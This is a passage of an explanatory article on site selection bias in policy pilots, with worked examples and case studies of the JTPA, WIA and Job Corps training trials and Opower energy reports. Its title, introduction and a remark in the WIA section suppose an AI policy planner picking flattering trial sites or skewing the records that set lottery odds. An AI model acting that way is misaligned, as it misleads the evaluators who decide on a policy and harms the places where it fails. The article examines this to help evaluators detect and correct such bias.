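# How an AI policy planner could choose trial sites that flatter its policy

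## Why a sound trial in a chosen place can mislead

Governments, companies and charities often try a policy in a few places before deciding whether to use it more widely. If the policy works better in the places they picked than it would in the rest, the trials overstate how well it would work more widely, even when nobody makes a mistake in running them. This error is called site selection bias. Economists have discussed it since the early 1990s, at first in connection with job training.

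The problem takes a new form if an AI system that plans policy (the planner) both proposes a policy and chooses where to try it. The planner would then answer for the results to an evaluator, the person or body that reads them and decides whether to use the policy more widely.

A *site* is a place or organisation where someone tries the policy or could apply it, such as a county, an electricity utility or a training centre. The *target population* is all the sites to which the policy may later apply, and a *pilot* is a trial in a few of them before the decision on wider use. In a *randomised trial*, people within a site are chosen at random to receive the policy. The *site effect* is the policy's average effect on the people of one site. It depends on those people, but also on the local economy and how the site carries out the policy, both of which Allcott (2015) counts as parts of the site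 in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*.

### Two questions about one result

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, treat finding out whether a policy worked where it ran and predicting whether it would work elsewhere as separate steps with separate assumptions. Random assignment helps with the first step. If chance alone decides who gets a place on a training course, those who get one and those who do not are alike on average, so a later difference in their earnings measures the effect of the course. But random assignment within the pilot site does not make that site similar to others.

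Hotz and colleagues give several reasons why a course that works in a trial may not work elsewhere. The people may differ, for instance in age or work history. Two courses with the same name may differ in content, or one may have better managers. And a course that enrols everyone eligible may work differently from one that enrols only a few, even if the pilot sites represent the country perfectly.

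A pilot's *external validity* is how far its result holds in the target population. Bouyamourn (2025) points out in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* that a multi-site trial's estimates are unbiased for the sites in it, because randomisation happens after the sites are chosen. The bias comes from differences between those sites and the target population, and nobody can detect it from the trial's results alone.

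### What a generalisation assumes

Anyone who applies a result from one site to another assumes, knowingly or not, that the effect is the same at both, at least for people with the same recorded characteristics. Allcott calls this the assumption of homogeneous site effects and thinks it is rarely plausible.

A trial with many pilot sites can rest on a weaker assumption, which Allcott calls "no site selection bias". Among people with the same observed characteristics, the average effect over a large number of pilot sites must equal the average effect in the other sites. Individual sites can differ as long as the differences average out, which is the argument for repeating a trial in many places. The assumption holds if someone chooses the sites at random, or nearly so. Allcott allows that evaluators who pick cities for their variety of size and region may come close enough.

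Most evaluators rely on *purposive selection*, the choice of sites by judgement, convenience or consent. Vaganay (2016), in *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, cites a review in which only seven of 273 randomised trials of social programmes were designed to represent the population of interest.

Even choosing trial sites by lottery reveals only the policy's average effect across places. Hotz and colleagues note that a random choice of pilot location does not identify the effect in another particular place. To predict the effect there, a county needs further assumptions about how it differs from the pilot sites.

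### The size of the gap

An identity from survey statistics gives the error exactly. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, state it for a sample of people's answers, and it carries over to sites without change:

*mean effect in pilot sites − mean effect in all sites = covariance of selection and site effect ÷ share of sites selected*

"Selection" here is a variable that equals 1 for a pilot site and 0 for any other site. Its covariance with the site effect is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Dividing the first term by the share of sites selected gives the mean effect in the pilot sites, and dividing the second by the same share gives the mean effect in all sites. The covariance divided by that share therefore equals the mean effect in the pilot sites minus the mean effect in all sites, which proves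 the identity.

In a hypothetical example, the planner is considering a scheme for people out of work in four towns of equal size. The scheme's effect is how much it raises the share of people in work a year later, in percentage points. The planner runs the pilot in Towns A and B.

| Town | Site effect | Selection | Effect minus its mean (2) | Selection minus its mean (0.5) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
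| A | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | −3 | 0 | −5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The products average 1.5, which is the covariance. Half the towns are in the pilot, so the gap is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. Comparing the means directly gives the same gap, since the pilot finds (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 and the true mean over the four towns is 2. If the scheme is worth its cost only when its mean effect is above 3 points, the evaluator will approve it even though it falls short, and it will harm Town D. The data from A and B can't reveal this, because they would be the same whatever the effects in C and D.

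Allcott's assumption compares the pilot sites with the *other* sites, which makes the gap look larger. Towns C and D average −1, so the gap is 6 points rather than 3. The gap to all sites always equals the gap to the other sites times the share of sites left out of the pilot.

Choosing the two towns by lot would not guarantee the right answer here. Pilots in the six possible pairs of towns would find 5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1. These average 2, so the method is unbiased, but with only two sites the result can still be far off, and one time in six the lot will pick A and B by chance.

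Bias can appear even if the planner doesn't fully control the choice of sites. Suppose it can only tilt the odds, so that the four towns enter a two-town pilot with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The pilot's estimate will then average 3.5, which is still 1.5 too high. *External Validity in Policy Evaluations that Choose Sites Purposively* (Olsen, Orr and colleagues, 2013) gives a formula for the general case. A World Bank blog post lists its three factors: how much effects vary across sites, how much the sites' chances of inclusion vary relative to their average, and how strongly effects and chances correlate. The bias is the product of these factors, so it is zero if any of them is zero, as when a policy works equally well everywhere.

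### Why more trials do not cure it

Enrolling more people in each pilot town would not help. Bouyamourn splits the expected squared error of a multi-site trial into the squared gap between the pilot sites and the population, and the sampling noise within the trial. A larger trial drives the noise towards zero, but the squared gap in the four towns stays at 9.

Adding more towns does not help either if the planner chooses them in the same way. Imagine 400 towns, a hundred like each of the four. A pilot in two, twenty or all two hundred of the A and B towns gives an estimate of 5. The estimate falls only when the planner runs out of favourable towns. Adding the hundred C towns lowers it to about 3.7, and adding the D towns, so that the pilot covers the whole country, lowers it to 2.

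Meanwhile, the evaluator grows more confident in the wrong number. For two hundred towns with effects of 6 and 4, the routine margin of error is roughly 0.14 either way. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out a formula, derived by Meng in 2018, for the size of random sample that would be as accurate as a given biased sample. For the two hundred chosen towns, that size is about 1.3, so one or two towns drawn at random would give about as accurate an estimate.

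*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) also infers from the same work that, relative to the typical error of a random sample of the same size, the error from a biased choice grows with the square root of the whole population. In the four-town case, the error of 3 points is about one and a half times the typical error of a random sample. With 400 towns, it is nearly eighteen times the typical error, because a random sample of 200 towns would be very accurate. So the larger the country, the less accurate the planner's choice of sites is compared with a random sample.

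### Three routes to the bias

The identity includes a covariance but no term for motive, so it gives the same 3 points whether someone picked Towns A and B to flatter the scheme or for reasons nobody thought about. The motive matters mainly because a rule that prevents one way of picking misleading sites may not prevent the others.

The simplest way a sound trial can mislead is that the planner, or whoever makes the decision, forecasts where the policy will do best and deliberately pilots it there. There can be good reasons for this. Allcott, drawing on 111 trials of energy reports to households, observes that starting with the most responsive people is cost-effective when capacity is limited or nobody yet knows whether the programme works. The result misleads only when someone reads it as a forecast for everybody.

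Requiring consent produces the same pattern even when the planner does not choose the sites. Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, models a researcher who must find willing sites for a policy that may make things worse. The site managers want good outcomes, as the researcher does, but they rely on their own forecasts and decline if they expect harm. In the four towns, if each manager forecasts correctly and joins only when the effect is positive, A, B and C take part and D stays out. The trial then finds an effect of about 3.7. Repeating it in other willing towns does not correct this, and Ahlin concludes that the result holds as a causal claim only for sites that would have agreed to take part. A sceptical town that refused therefore has good statistical grounds for discounting the result.

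It is less clear how often the need for sites' consent biases results in practice. Ahlin also cites a study by Belot and James of a school nutrition programme, which found little sign of bias in the estimated effects even though few sites agreed to join. In simulations described by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, choosing sites at random led to less bias than choosing them deliberately, even when a large share of sites declined.

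Bias can also arise when nobody forecasts the results. A trait may make a site more likely to take part and also make the policy work better there. Allcott's example is competence, since randomised trials need capable partner organisations, which probably run more effective programmes. A trait can also bias the estimate downwards. An organisation keen on new ideas may already run several good programmes in the same field, which leaves less for a new one to achieve.

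British employment policy shows how hard it can be to tell these routes apart from outside. Vaganay examined 68 pilots that the Department for Work and Pensions and its predecessors commissioned between 1997 and 2010, and checked which of England's 40 job-centre districts hosted them. Policy teams chose the sites with advice from researchers and often invited district managers to bid, so the selection involved both deliberate choice and consent. Vaganay hypothesised that the pilots would favour districts likely to inflate the effect, but found that they did not. They did consistently favour some districts, including those with heavier caseloads. This may have distorted the results if a heavy caseload changes what a scheme achieves. Vaganay could not establish whether anyone intended it.

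How the sites were chosen also determines how much of the bias an evaluator can correct afterwards. If the choice depended only on recorded traits, such as income or caseload, the evaluator can reweight the pilot to match the target population. If it depended on a forecast of the effect itself, the bias is harder to correct, because the forecast may draw on things the records leave out. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) approximates the full bias in this situation. When participation follows the predicted effect, the full bias is at least as large as the part that reweighting removes, and it runs in the same direction. In the extreme case where participation follows the true effect, the full bias is that part divided by the share of the variation in effects that the recorded traits explain. In that case, if reweighting lowers an estimate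 by half a point and the traits explain a quarter of the variation, the whole correction should be about two points. The approximation is exact only as the choice of participants approaches a random one, though Andrews and Oster found that it held up in a simulation with a good deal of selection on unrecorded factors. The evaluator must still judge what share of the variation the traits explain, because that depends on what the chooser knew that isn't in the records.

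## Job-training centres that refused: the National JTPA Study

Choosing sites at random removes the bias only if the chosen sites agree to take part. In the late 1980s the US Department of Labor wanted to test its job-training programme for poor people at a random sample of local training centres. Most of the first centres contacted refused, and the trial went ahead with sixteen centres that volunteered. After the results were published, Congress cut the programme's spending on young people by four-fifths.

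The programme took its name from the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982. According to Heckman and Smith (2000) in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*, it had more than 600 centres and a budget of about $1 billion a year. The federal government supplied the money and the broad rules, but each centre decided whom to train and how. The budget covered only about 3 per cent of eligible people, so the centres had plenty of choice about whom to train. The policy also varied from one site to the next, with some centres relying more on classes in a trade and others on subsidies to employers who trained people on the job, or on help with looking for work.

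### Why the department settled for volunteers

The department first planned to compare trainees with similar people outside the programme, without a randomised trial. Researchers had evaluated JTPA's predecessor that way and reached contradictory results, all from the same survey of trainees. One study found that training raised adult men's earnings by $200 a year, and another that it lowered them by $690. According to *The National JTPA Study* (1993), the U.S. Department of Labor's official report, the department asked a panel of experts what to do, and the panel recommended randomised trials at centres that volunteered. The panel knew that some centres would decline and that a representative sample would be hard to get, but it decided that this did not matter until there were valid estimates for the centres in the study.

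That is reasonable as a first step, but Congress also had to decide about the centres outside the study.

The study's designers still planned to choose the sites at random, though they admitted this might be difficult. Barnow and Smith, who both worked on another part of the study, write in *Employment and Training Programs* (2015) that the attempt "failed miserably". The recruiters had to approach over 200 centres to find sixteen that would join. Hotz had already discussed in *Designing Experimental Evaluations of Social Programs* (1992) how hard it is to impose an experiment on a programme that is already running, and how this limits the conclusions.

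The law did not require centres to take part. Those that declined objected most often to turning applicants away for the sake of a study, which they thought ethically doubtful and bad for public relations. The trial randomly assigned some applicants to a control group and barred them from the programme for 18 months. Even if a centre's director was willing, its staff, its council of local employers, the organisations that provided the training and local government officials also had to agree, so any of them could stop the site from joining.

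The trial also made centres recruit more people, because it gave places to two out of every three suitable applicants. A centre that normally served 200 people had to find 300 to fill the same number of places. Barnow and Smith report that many centres worried about the quality of the extra applicants. If these people gained less from training than the usual trainees, the trial would understate the programme's normal effect even at the centres that took part. The Department of Labor acknowledged this possibility but had no evidence to check it against.

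The department paid the centres nearly $1 million to cover their costs and win them over. It also made concessions on the design, such as letting centres give people in the control group a list of other places to get training. One centre's list ran to more than ten pages. Among young men whom staff had recommended for classroom training, about 35 per cent of the control group got such training elsewhere, compared with 55 per cent of those with a place in the programme who got it. Many in the control group would no doubt have found training without a list, but the concession made the two groups more alike, so it was harder to see what the training achieved.

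The recruiters themselves ruled out centres in the largest urban areas because of the cost, and those serving fewer than 500 people a year because they would have added too little data. They also passed over some that might have been willing but were having administrative difficulties. Otherwise they looked for variety, and avoided choosing a group made up of unusually successful or unsuccessful centres. The final sixteen included Oakland in California, Jersey City in New Jersey and Butte in Montana. The department stated plainly that no one could generalise from the sixteen to the whole country.

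A planner that chose its pilot sites by lottery could have the same problem. Unless the planner or the evaluator can require sites to take part, the lottery determines only which sites are invited.

### The result and the budget cut

The trial enrolled 20,601 people between November 1987 and September 1989. In the 18 months after joining the trial, young men with access to the programme earned on average $854 less than those in the control group. If the programme had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The programme had a negligible effect on young women's earnings.

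Congress cut funding for the youth part of the programme from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995. Heckman and Smith attribute the cut to the study's estimates. The department had warned that the findings alone could not serve as a blueprint for action.

The cut may still have been justified. Heckman and Smith think it more likely that the programme had no effect on young men's earnings than that it lowered them, but a programme with no effect is also hard to defend. They estimate that classroom training raised earnings compared with no training at all, though probably not by enough to justify its cost to society.

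### Would another set of centres have given another answer?

Repeating the study at other centres would have been the direct way to find out. The first study had cost around $30 million, and nobody repeated it. Heckman and Smith used the existing data and acknowledged that this was a substitute for a second trial.

They first estimated the effect at each centre separately. One of the sixteen had enrolled no young people in the trial, which left fifteen. For young men, the estimates ranged from a loss of $6,555 at one centre to a gain of $4,433 at another, and eleven of the fifteen were negative.

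They then ran a simulation. A computer drew fifteen centres at random from the fifteen in the trial, putting each one back before the next draw, so some came up several times and others not at all. It combined the data from the centres drawn into a single estimate, and repeated this 100,000 times.

| Result across 100,000 simulated sets | Young men | Young women |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | −$920 | −$146 |
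| Middle 90 per cent of estimates | −$1,664 to −$158 | −$648 to $312 |
| Negative | 98% | 70% |
| Negative and significant at the 5 per cent level | 53% | 6% |
| Positive and significant at the 5 per cent level | 0.01% | 0.5% |

In almost half the simulated sets, the loss for young men was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Heckman and Smith considered this very important because policymakers often treat an insignificant result as no effect. They saw the simulation as strong evidence that the result depended on which centres took part.

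Their other figures suggest a more cautious reading, because chance alone could scatter the estimates widely. The trial had on average only 117 young men at each centre, and at the two extreme centres the standard error (the typical size of chance errors) was over $3,000. One way to check the scatter is to divide each centre's distance from the overall average (weighted towards the more precise estimates) by that centre's standard error, square the result and add up the squares. The total for the fifteen centres is about 14.8. If the programme had exactly the same effect everywhere, the total would be about 14 on average. Heckman and Smith ran formal tests and also could not reject the possibility that all the centres had the same effect.

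The small excess of 14.8 over 14 suggests a standard deviation of about $400 in the true site effects, but the data are too limited to rule out zero or $2,000. The effects of training programmes can differ that much from place to place. Heckman and Smith cite a trial of a Californian welfare-to-work programme with an average of over 3,000 people per county. The gain in earnings over three years ranged from $260 in Los Angeles County to $3,113 in Riverside County. With samples of that size, chance could not explain the larger differences.

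Chance also explains much of what happened in the simulation. The simulated estimates for young men had a standard deviation of $458, almost the same as the ordinary standard error of the trial's combined estimate, $467. On average they lay about two standard errors below zero, which is roughly the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level. An estimate that close to the threshold would not be significant in about half of repeated studies, even if every centre had the same true effect. The simulation therefore shows that the finding for young men was fragile, but it is much weaker evidence that the choice of centres caused this.

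A simulation of this kind also provides no information about the centres that refused, because it draws only on centres that volunteered. In the same way, redrawing from Towns A and B could never produce the true mean of 2. Heckman and Smith recognised the problem and thought their simulation probably understated how much results would vary between random samples of all the centres.

The estimates also depended on how much weight each volunteer centre received. Several centres left the trial early, so their trainees made up too small a share of the sample. When Heckman and Smith weighted each centre by the number of people who passed through its programme in a year, the estimated loss for young women grew from $192 to $609. For young men it shrank from $893 to $661 and was no longer close to statistically significant.

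### Which way the bias ran

The sixteen centres all chose to take part, and the trial still found poor results for young people, so self-selection does not guarantee a flattering result. In Ahlin's model it tends to produce one because managers decline when they expect the policy to do harm. The centres that refused to join the JTPA study mostly gave reasons that concerned the trial rather than the training. A centre could dislike turning people away by lottery whether it trains people well or badly. If a centre's reasons for refusing are unrelated to the effect of its training, its refusal makes the sample smaller without biasing it.

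But a bad result does not prove that the volunteer centres were worse than the rest. Suppose the programme truly lowered young men's earnings by $900 at the volunteer centres and by $1,500 at the others. The trial would then have made the programme look better than it was, while still finding that it lowered earnings.

The identity from survey statistics shows how little it would take for the bias to matter. Writing the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations gives:

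*gap = correlation of selection and site effect × standard deviation of site effects × √(share of sites left out ÷ share selected)*

With sixteen centres out of about 600, the square root is about 6. Even a correlation of 0.1 between joining the trial and the size of a centre's effect would put the volunteers' average effect 0.6 standard deviations above the national one. If the standard deviation is $400, the gap is about $240. If it is $2,000, the gap is about $1,200, which is more than the estimated loss for young men. A correlation of −0.1 would give gaps of the same size in the other direction.

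The choice of centres could have biased the results in either direction. The recruiters passed over centres with administrative difficulties, which made the programme look better than it was if well-run centres also train people better. Leaving out the big cities could have made it look worse. Heckman and Smith give a hypothetical example in which large centres achieve more because of their scale, so a sample with too few of them understates the programme's effect.

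It is hard to tell from the data which of these arguments is right. Heckman and Smith checked whether centres that did well for one group, such as adult women, also did well for others, as they would if management or the local economy drove the results. None of the correlations was significant at the 5 per cent level, and most were small. This might mean that the type of centre mattered little, in which case the refusals did little to distort the results. But estimates this noisy would also hide a real correlation. And without known traits that predict the effect, an evaluator has no basis for reweighting the sixteen centres to resemble the other 600.

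Trials of other programmes make it less likely that training produced large gains at the centres that refused. An earlier trial had found that subsidised work experience had negligible effects on young people who had dropped out of school. Interim results from another programme for school dropouts, run at thirteen sites, showed young men earning $667 less in the second year than they would have without it. These results support the general conclusion that training did little for disadvantaged young people in those years, but they can't show whether the centres that volunteered for the JTPA study were better or worse than those that refused.

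Only results from the refusing centres could have settled that, and nobody collected them. Allcott could compare the first sites with later ones when he studied household energy reports, but JTPA had no second round of trials. The *WIA Gold Standard Evaluation*, the department's study of the programme that replaced JTPA, selected its sites at random.

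## Job-training sites drawn by lot, or all included

Most JTPA centres turned away the US Department of Labor's recruiters. The department later tested another programme, Job Corps, by taking applicants from almost the whole country instead of choosing sites. Some twenty years after the JTPA refusals, it again drew training sites by lot, and this time 26 of the 30 agreed to take part.

The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 replaced JTPA. Its two programmes for adults, one of them only for people who had lost their jobs, served about 8 million people in 2013 at a cost of about $2 billion. As under JTPA, local bodies decided how to run them. Anyone could use the "core" services, such as job listings. People who could not find adequate work that way could get "intensive" services, mostly one-to-one help from an employment counsellor, and some went on to training. In 2008 the department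 launched a randomised trial of the intensive services and the training. Mathematica Policy Research, which ran the trial, decided not to rely on volunteer sites because they might be unusually effective or ineffective.

### How the draw worked

The researchers started with all 585 local areas that existed in March 2008. They removed 22 outside the 48 contiguous states because of travel costs and language barriers. They also removed 76 that gave intensive services to fewer than 100 people a year, where a trial would have cost a lot and added little data. The remaining 487 areas served more than 98 per cent of the people who received intensive services on the mainland.

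The next step was to divide the list into strata (groups of sites that share a known trait), in this case the department's six administrative regions. Each region got places in the trial roughly in proportion to its share of the people served, from three in the mid-Atlantic states to seven in the Midwest. The lottery therefore could not fill the trial with areas from one part of the country.

Within each region, areas that served more people were more likely to be chosen. The U.S. Department of Labor's *WIA Gold Standard Evaluation, Part B of supporting statement* (2012) explains the procedure. The researchers listed each area once for every person it served, so an area with 200 people appeared 200 times. If a region had 1,000 entries and four places in the sample, the researchers would pick a random starting point, say the 50th entry, and take every 250th entry after it. They would then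 choose the areas at the 50th, 300th, 550th and 800th entries. New York City and the Gulf Coast of Texas served so many people that they were certain to be chosen.

The researchers had first sorted each list by the size of the area, its state and the share of people who went on to training, so that equal steps down the list would reach different kinds of area. They also simulated 2,000 draws to test the method. Nationally, 57 per cent of people who received intensive services went on to training, and in the middle 80 per cent of the simulated draws the figure was between 50 and 59 per cent. Other methods did well on average, but an unlucky draw could produce an unrepresentative sample.

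An area's chance of being drawn depended on how many people it reported serving, and some areas had begun to record almost everyone as receiving intensive services. New York state received 7 per cent of the programmes' funding but reported nearly 20 per cent of the people in those services. The researchers cut its figures to about 35 per cent of what it had reported, since otherwise its areas would have been too likely to enter the trial. There is no sign that New York wanted to influence the draw. But whoever keeps the records can bias a lottery in this way without changing how the draw is done, and an AI planner that also managed the data could do the same.

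### Correcting for unequal chances

Unequal chances of selection need not bias the result, as long as the evaluator knows them and none is zero. In the earlier example of a two-town pilot, Towns A, B, C and D had chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

An evaluator who knows these odds can undo the tilt by dividing each chosen town's effect by its chance of selection, adding the results and dividing the total by four, the number of towns. If the pilot runs in A and B, the estimate is (6/0.8 + 4/0.6) / 4, or about 3.5. A draw like the one for WIA, from a list with eight entries for A, six for B, four for C and two for D, can produce only three pairs of towns.

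| Towns drawn | Chance of this pair | Plain mean | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| A and C | 40% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| B and D | 20% | 0.5 | −2.1 |
| Average over many draws | | 3.5 | 2.0 |

With the weights, the estimates average out to the true mean of 2, but a draw that includes Town D is still off by about 4 points because D counts five times. If the planner had given Town D no chance of being drawn, no weight could have made up for its absence.

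The right weights also depend on whether the question is about the average unemployed person or the average town. Suppose the four towns have 400, 300, 200 and 100 people out of work. The odds of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 are then proportional to these numbers, so the plain mean of 3.5 is correct for the average unemployed person. It is higher than the average town's gain of 2 points because most unemployed people live in the towns where the scheme works well.

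The WIA researchers wanted to estimate the effect on the average person, so they gave each area a chance of being drawn in proportion to its size. They also planned to put a larger share of people into the control groups in small areas than in large ones. Small areas were less likely to be drawn, but people in them were more likely to enter a control group if they were, so everyone had a similar overall chance of entering one.

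The final analysis still used weights because the trial did not follow the plan exactly. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) lists corrections for an area's chance of being drawn, its chance of agreeing to join, the share of its people who consented, and changes in the odds of entering each group. The researchers knew the chance of being drawn exactly because they had set it. They had to estimate the chance of agreeing from an area's recorded traits, so this correction could miss anything the records left out.

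### How the recruiters won consent

The Act required the department to carry out at least one trial with a control group, but the department concluded that it had no legal power to make any area join. It promised the areas between $20,000 and $535,000 each, an average of $84,203. The JTPA study had paid its sixteen centres about $60,000 each in late-1980s dollars, so higher payments do not explain the better response.

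The researchers had studied the JTPA failure and designed the WIA trial to be less of a burden on sites. JTPA centres had to place one in three suitable applicants in a control group. In the WIA trial, about 6 per cent could use only core services, and another 6 per cent could also have intensive services but no training. The other 88 per cent could receive everything as usual. Areas therefore needed few extra applicants, and everyone could still get at least core services.

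Such small control groups make a trial's result less precise than groups of equal size would for the same total number of people. The loss of precision was acceptable in the WIA trial because it enrolled 35,665 people, so even 6 per cent came to almost 2,200.

Other concessions helped. The limits on services lasted 15 months, although the study followed people for 30. Areas could ask to exempt someone in unusual hardship, which reassured staff even though the researchers granted only one exemption. One area insisted on enrolling people for two months instead of about a year, and the researchers agreed, to keep the area in the study.

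A senior official at the department telephoned every area drawn, and recruiters then visited most of them at least twice. Recruitment took 18 months. McConnell, Schochet and colleagues (2013) report in a conference account of the work, *Adjusting Experimental Evaluation Designs to Encourage Site Participation*, that local staff did not accept the argument that a lottery is fair, but did respond to the argument that the programmes needed the evaluation for their long-run health. The second argument could bias which areas consent, since it probably appeals most to those that expect good results.

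The conference account gives the final count as 26 of the 30 areas, or 87 per cent. Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) confirms the number and reports that two replacements brought the total to 28.

### What the refusals could hide

The four areas that refused were unusual. On average, 77 per cent of the people in their intensive services went on to training, compared with 53 per cent in the areas that agreed. Three of the four were among the seven areas in the Midwest.

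When the researchers made the draw, they also listed five similar areas, in order, for each of the thirty in case it refused. This kept recruiters from later choosing areas that seemed willing or promising. Two of the refusals came too late for the researchers to find replacements. They replaced the other two areas with Southeast Michigan and, after one more refusal, Chicago. These matched the areas they replaced in region and roughly in size, but sent far fewer people to training.

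Replacing a site in this way removes the bias only if, among similar areas, willingness to join is unrelated to the size of the effect. The U.S. Department of Labor acknowledged that the national estimate would otherwise be biased and planned to compare the results with and without the replacements.

Even so, a few refusals can distort the estimate only to a limited extent, because the error shrinks as the share of sites left out falls. Each area drawn stood for roughly the same number of people nationally, so the four refusals left out about 13 per cent of them. If the programmes raised earnings by $1,000 less in those four areas than in the others, the trial would overstate the average effect by about $130. In the JTPA study, more than nine in ten of the centres approached did not join, so the same $1,000 difference would have produced an error of more than $900.

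By the same reasoning, refusals could have changed the size of the gain in the trial's main early finding, but they can hardly have created it. McConnell, Fortson and colleagues (2016), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, found from the first 15 months of data that intensive services raised quarterly earnings by about $600, or 17 per cent. People without those services were therefore earning about $3,500 a quarter. If the 26 areas that agreed gained $600 on average, the average over all thirty would be zero only if intensive services lowered earnings in the other four by $3,900 a quarter, which is more than people there are likely to have earned.

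The small number of sites left more room for error. The researchers settled on thirty areas as a compromise between precision and cost. With 28 areas, if the true effects had a standard deviation of $500 a quarter, the random selection of sites alone would give a margin of error of roughly $190. A standard deviation of $1,500 would give a margin of about $560, almost as large as the effect. Stratification narrows these margins to the extent that effects vary with region or the other traits used to sort the list.

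Leaving out the smallest areas hardly affects the national average, because they serve so few people, but it means the trial provides no direct evidence about those areas. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the people staff screened, including veterans, who have priority for these services. So even a trial with randomly drawn sites represented only part of the population the programmes served.

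### Taking applicants from the whole programme

Job Corps offers education and job training to disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, most of whom live at its centres while they study. It had 110 centres at the time of the trial described in *National Job Corps Study* (Burghardt, McConnell and colleagues, 1999). The researchers included all the agencies that recruited for the programme in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC. Between November 1994 and February 1996, they processed nearly 81,000 applications from eligible people and randomly assigned 5,977 applicants to a control group that could not join Job Corps for three years.

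This design leaves out almost no sites, so it removes almost all site selection bias and random error from sampling sites. The researchers excluded four agencies in Alaska, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, seven special programmes that held less than half a per cent of the places, and former participants. Centres outside the mainland had only about 3 per cent of all places.

Including every agency also meant that no single agency had to turn many people away, since on average only 7.4 per cent of applicants entered the control group. But the researchers had to train about 900 staff from 100 agencies, and they checked every application before the applicant could go to a centre. The checks worked well, with fewer than 0.6 per cent of eligible applicants escaping the lottery and only 1.4 per cent of the control group getting into Job Corps early.

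A trial that covers a whole programme can also disrupt all of it. The share of Job Corps places in use fell from 96 per cent in January 1995 to under 80 per cent in July. Burghardt and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the fall to the loss of the people in the control group, and most of it to other causes, including bad publicity and stricter rules on drugs and violence. A trial in a few sites would have left most centres undisturbed.

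The design also left the control group with about 54 people per centre, too few to measure the effect at each one. The researchers could compare broad types of centre, such as large and small ones, but someone deciding which centres to expand or close would need more evidence.

The main limitation for a planner with a new policy is that this design needs a programme that already runs everywhere. A pilot comes before that stage, so someone still has to choose its sites.

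Job Corps also shows how lottery rules can give people a reason to misreport. The programme had trouble recruiting women to live at its centres, and staff feared that the trial would leave places empty. The researchers considered giving women lower odds of entering the control group if recruiters expected them to live at a centre. They rejected this because recruiters could have improved an applicant's chance of a place by recording a false expectation. Instead, they based the lower odds on where a woman lived, which was harder to manipulate.

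### Why these studies succeeded where JTPA failed

| | JTPA study | WIA study | Job Corps study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites in the trial | 16 volunteers, after recruiters approached over 200 | 26 of 30 drawn by lot, plus 2 replacements | Nearly all recruiting agencies |
| Applicants denied some or all services | 1 in 3 | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 14 |
| Length of the restriction | 18 months | 15 months | 3 years |
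| Department's hold over the sites | No power to require participation | No power to require participation | Ran the programme centrally and hired contractors |

The Job Corps study kept people out of the program for longer than the other studies did, so a long restriction does not by itself make a representative trial impossible. But the department ran Job Corps centrally and hired contractors to do the recruiting, so it could make the lottery part of the admissions process. It did not have that control over the local areas in the WIA study.

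The WIA study is therefore the closer comparison with JTPA, since in both cases the department had to persuade independent local bodies to take part. The most important difference is probably that the WIA study used smaller control groups. Mathematica Policy Research reports that this was the deciding factor for some areas. The smaller groups also addressed the two main JTPA complaints, about turning people away and finding enough extra applicants. However, the researchers also changed the other terms of the trial and involved senior officials more closely, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

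It is also uncertain how well this approach would work for smaller policies. The WIA researchers could keep the control groups small because tens of thousands of people were applying for services. In a pilot with 500 participants, a 6 per cent control group would have only about 30 people. The pilot would need a larger control group to measure the policy's effect, and sites might then refuse to take part for the same reasons that the JTPA centres gave.

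## Energy reports to households: the 111 Opower trials

To find out how far volunteer sites mislead, someone has to measure the policy's effect in the other sites too. Nobody did that at the JTPA centres that refused, or in the four areas that turned down the WIA trial. The comparison is possible for a letter about electricity use, which the American company Opower first tested in ten sites. Similar randomised trials followed in 101 more. Allcott used the first ten sites to predict the average result in the others, and the predictions were a third to a half too high.

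### One letter and 111 trials

Opower calls the letter a Home Energy Report. A bar graph on the front page compares the household's energy use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size. The second page usually gives energy-saving tips chosen to suit the home. The letter carries the name of the local electricity utility and arrives every one to three months. Households receive it without signing up, and only about 0.6 per cent opt out in the first year.

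The programme runs by post, so a utility can easily leave a random group of customers off the mailing list and compare their electricity use with everyone else's. All but a few very small utilities did so. By February 2013 Opower had started 111 trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve US households. Many utilities began with some of their customers and added others later in separate trials, so a "site" here means the group of customers in one trial.

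These trials are a better test of site selection bias than the job training trials because the policy hardly varied and the sites were much larger. Opower's customers all received much the same letter, so differences in its effect probably came from the people and the places. The Opower sites had on average 77,200 households, compared with 117 young men at each JTPA centre.

The energy reports cut electricity use by an average of 1.31 per cent in the first year, with effects at individual sites ranging from 0.50 to 2.63 per cent. The site effects had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, while their average standard error was 0.18. Allcott estimates that about 87 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between sites. That implies the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, almost a third of the average effect.

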